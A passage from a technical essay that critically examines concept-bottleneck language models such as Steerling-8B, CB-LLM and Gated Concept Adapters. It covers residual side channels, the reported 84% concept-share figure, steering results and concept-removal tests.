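The final layer therefore receives h, whatever the concepts are. Suppose that the token "cuckoo" has a score of 5. Three very different sets of concepts would all explain it exactly:

| Concepts | Known | Discovered | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
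| Random vectors | −2 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The decomposition is exact because the residual is computed by subtraction, so its exactness is not evidence that the concepts matter. If nobody edits the concepts, Steerling-8B gives the same output as a model whose final layer takes h directly as input and whose concept scores are an auxiliary output. Madsen and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that a dominant residual could leave the decomposition "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

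They also want explanations to predict the effect of an edit, and point out that an additive concept layer does this without error. If someone raises a concept's score from 0.2 to 0.8 and leaves ε at its old value, the token's score changes by exactly 0.6 · Kᵢ·W_y. But adding any vector to h, even a random one, has an equally predictable effect on a linear layer's output. And if the model recalculated ε after the edit, the change would cancel out.

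The same cancellation weakens the language-modelling loss. When a training step changes k̂, ε changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the sum stays the same. Madsen and colleagues counter this with dropout, which randomly sets parts of the residual to zero, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% in mid-training. The final layer must then rely more on k̂ + û, so training favours making k̂ and û informative. However, dropout does not distinguish between labelled and discovered concepts, so the final layer can still rely mostly on û.

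### Which version uses the residual

The company's descriptions of the design differ. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) defined the final layer's input as k̂ + û alone and wrote that every prediction must go through concepts. The 2026 announcement and paper both include the residual, ε. The paper also lists a dropout rate for ε in Steerling-8B's training settings, so the released model feeds the residual to the output.

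Madsen and colleagues showed why by training a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, both with and without the residual. Without it, the model was worse at predicting text throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four ways to continue a text, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual and 25% for guessing.

In the 2025 design, the sum does not have to equal h, so the concept scores determine the output. But most of those scores belong to unlabelled concepts, so even this design has a large side channel alongside its named concepts.

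### The 84% figure

Guide Labs reported that over 84% of the "token-level contribution" on held-out text comes from the concept module. The paper defines a measure of this kind:

concept share = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The share, averaged over predictions, was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after mid-training and 89.3% after the company trained the model to follow instructions.

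The formula ignores signs, so contributions that cancel each other still count. If the known concepts add 10 to a token's score, the discovered concepts subtract 10, and the residual adds 2, then the concept share is 20/22, or 91%, even though the net score of 2 comes entirely from the residual.

The share also counts contributions that do not affect the choice of token. Suppose the concepts add 8 to both "cuckoo" and "sparrow", and the residual adds 2 to "cuckoo" only. The concept share for "cuckoo" is 80%, but only the residual makes "cuckoo" more likely than "sparrow". Discovered concepts could easily produce such a constant, since reproducing even the parts of h that hardly vary lowers the reconstruction loss.

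The figure combines the named concepts with the discovered ones, which is its biggest limitation for anyone who wants to read the named concepts. A model would have a share of 100% even if it put everything into the discovered concepts, û, and nothing into the named ones. The released code can split each token's score into the three parts, so users can measure each part's share themselves.

An experiment by Madsen and colleagues suggests that the discovered concepts account for much of the concept share. Compressing the discovered vectors lowered the share in a smaller model from about 90% to about 80%, while its language performance stayed the same. The share can evidently change by ten points without much change in the labelled concepts or the quality of the predictions.

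Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished model and found only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. This test is better evidence than the 84% figure because it measures the effect of changing the model. The result seems to conflict with the HellaSwag experiment, but the smaller model in that experiment was trained without a residual from the start. By the end of Steerling-8B's training, k̂ + û apparently contained most of the information needed for these tasks.

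The removal test leaves all the discovered concepts in place. To test the labelled concepts, one could treat û and ε together as the side channel and calculate Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score.

These are the company's own measurements, and it is unclear whether anyone else has repeated them. Outsiders can run the model, and Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes doing so on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer for AI work.

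### Whether the labels affect the predictions

During training, Madsen and colleagues sometimes replaced k̂ with a version built from the correct labels, partly to limit leakage. In a smaller model, they compared continuing to replace it half the time with phasing out the replacement completely.

They then asked an AI judge to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each concept's vector favours match the concept's name. The average reached about 3.7 when the replacement continued but stalled near 2.6 when it stopped. Both versions predicted text equally well, so the named concepts could lose much of their meaning without hurting performance, as one would expect if the predictions depended little on that meaning.

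The separation between labelled and discovered concepts is also fragile. After instruction training, the concept share rose to its highest value, but the independence loss nearly doubled, from 1.55 to 2.86. A higher loss means more overlap between the two, so û may still contain the old value of a concept after someone corrects its score.

Madsen and colleagues came closest to an intervention test when they steered the model. They added a concept's vector to the hidden states of several layers while the model wrote, and an AI judge rated the text from 0 to 2. These are the averages for 72 random concepts:

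| Model and method | Expresses the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| After main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 |

After the main run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly Madsen and colleagues steered. They associate this problem with rarer concepts. In mid-training they added two losses for steered text. One rewards a high score for the added concept, and the other rewards output tokens typical of it. The second resembles the intervention loss for image models because it trains the output to respond to a labelled concept.

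The gain from these losses is hard to separate from the gain from further training. In a shorter comparison, a mid-training run without the losses scored 1.21 for expressing the concept, and one with them scored 1.24. Text quality improved more, from 0.99 to 1.14.

Steering shows that the model responds to a concept's vector. But steering changes h before the model splits h, so û and ε can change too. Developers can also steer ordinary language models, which have no concept layer, by adding vectors. Steering can therefore work well even if the model's unsteered predictions depend little on the labelled scores.

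### Removing concepts from the unsupervised layer

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) introduces CB-LLM, a text generator that has a similar division but protects the concepts differently. A concept layer and an unsupervised layer both feed the final layer. During training, a linear classifier learns to predict the concept from the unsupervised layer's output, while the unsupervised layer learns to make that prediction fail.

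A model that writes film reviews might have "negative" as one of its concepts. If the unsupervised layer no longer reveals the tone, the final layer must get it from the concept layer to choose between "dull" and "delightful". The concept loss alone would not ensure this, because the unsupervised layer could also supply the tone. Even with the extra training, the concept matters only where the next word depends on tone, and a linear classifier can miss information about tone that the unsupervised layer holds in more complicated patterns.

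*Gated Concept Adapters* tested CB-LLM's text classifier on news articles covering four topics. In a single run, the classifier was 94.5% accurate, compared with 94.8% for an ordinary network. Removing the concepts that most supported the predicted topic lowered that topic's probability by 31 percentage points, while removing random concepts lowered it by 0.4 points. This is good evidence that the classifier depends on its concept scores. It does not show whether the generator does too, because the generator's unsupervised layer provides a second route to the output.

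### Concepts without concept labels

In *Gated Concept Adapters*, the final predictor receives only concept dimensions, so the prediction cannot bypass them. Small modules compute these dimensions from several layers of a pretrained network. Training uses no concept labels, only the task loss and extra losses that encourage the dimensions to be selective and not to duplicate each other. After training, AI models suggest names for the dimensions.

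The main test removes the dimensions that most support a label. The table shows how many percentage points the label's probability fell. Removing the same number of random dimensions lowered it by less than 3 points in every case:

| Model | Emotions in short comments | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters with the extra losses | 28 | 40 |
| Adapters with the task loss only | 37 | 5 |
| Adapters with the extra losses, on a frozen network already trained for the task | 47 | 43 |
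| CB-LLM | – | 31 |
| HI-Concept, another concept-based classifier | – | 86 |

All the adapter models depend completely on their concept dimensions, because their predictors receive nothing else. Yet the drop ranges from 5 to 47 points. Its size seems to depend largely on how concentrated the evidence is, because removing a few of many overlapping dimensions changes little. On the news articles, the ten most active dimensions held 50% of the activity in the model with the extra losses, but only 10% in the model without them. On emotions, the model without the extra losses had the larger drop, so these losses do not reliably increase the measured dependence.

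The comparison with random removal also favours the chosen dimensions, whatever they represent. Suppose a predictor adds up ten contributions, five of +1 and five of −1. Removing two of the positive ones lowers the score by 2, while removing two at random leaves it unchanged on average.

The dimensions' names need separate evidence because no labels tie a dimension to a concept during training. *Gated Concept Adapters* reports that some names were too broad and others described the wrong end of a dimension's scale.

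The dimensions can still be useful for changing a model's behaviour. In a classifier for toxic comments, changing the identity group mentioned in a comment shifted the toxicity score by 0.45 on average. A small set of learned multipliers on the dimensions reduced this shift to 0.24, while the F1 score for toxicity fell from 70.8% to 69.8%. This correction did not require knowing what the dimensions meant.

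Giving the predictor only concept dimensions usually reduces accuracy. On emotions, the average F1 score over all labels was 45.9% with the adapters and extra losses, compared with 52.3% for an ordinary network. Starting from a frozen network already trained for the task raised the score to 50.9%.

In the test closest to text generation, the language model Qwen filled in a missing verb, choosing from its whole vocabulary. The version with concepts chose the right word 50.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% for a version without them. Removing the most supportive dimensions changed the concept version's answer in 36% of cases, while removing random ones changed it in 3%. Writing a whole text is much harder than filling in one word, and the strict design might lose more accuracy there, as the smaller Steerling model did without its residual.
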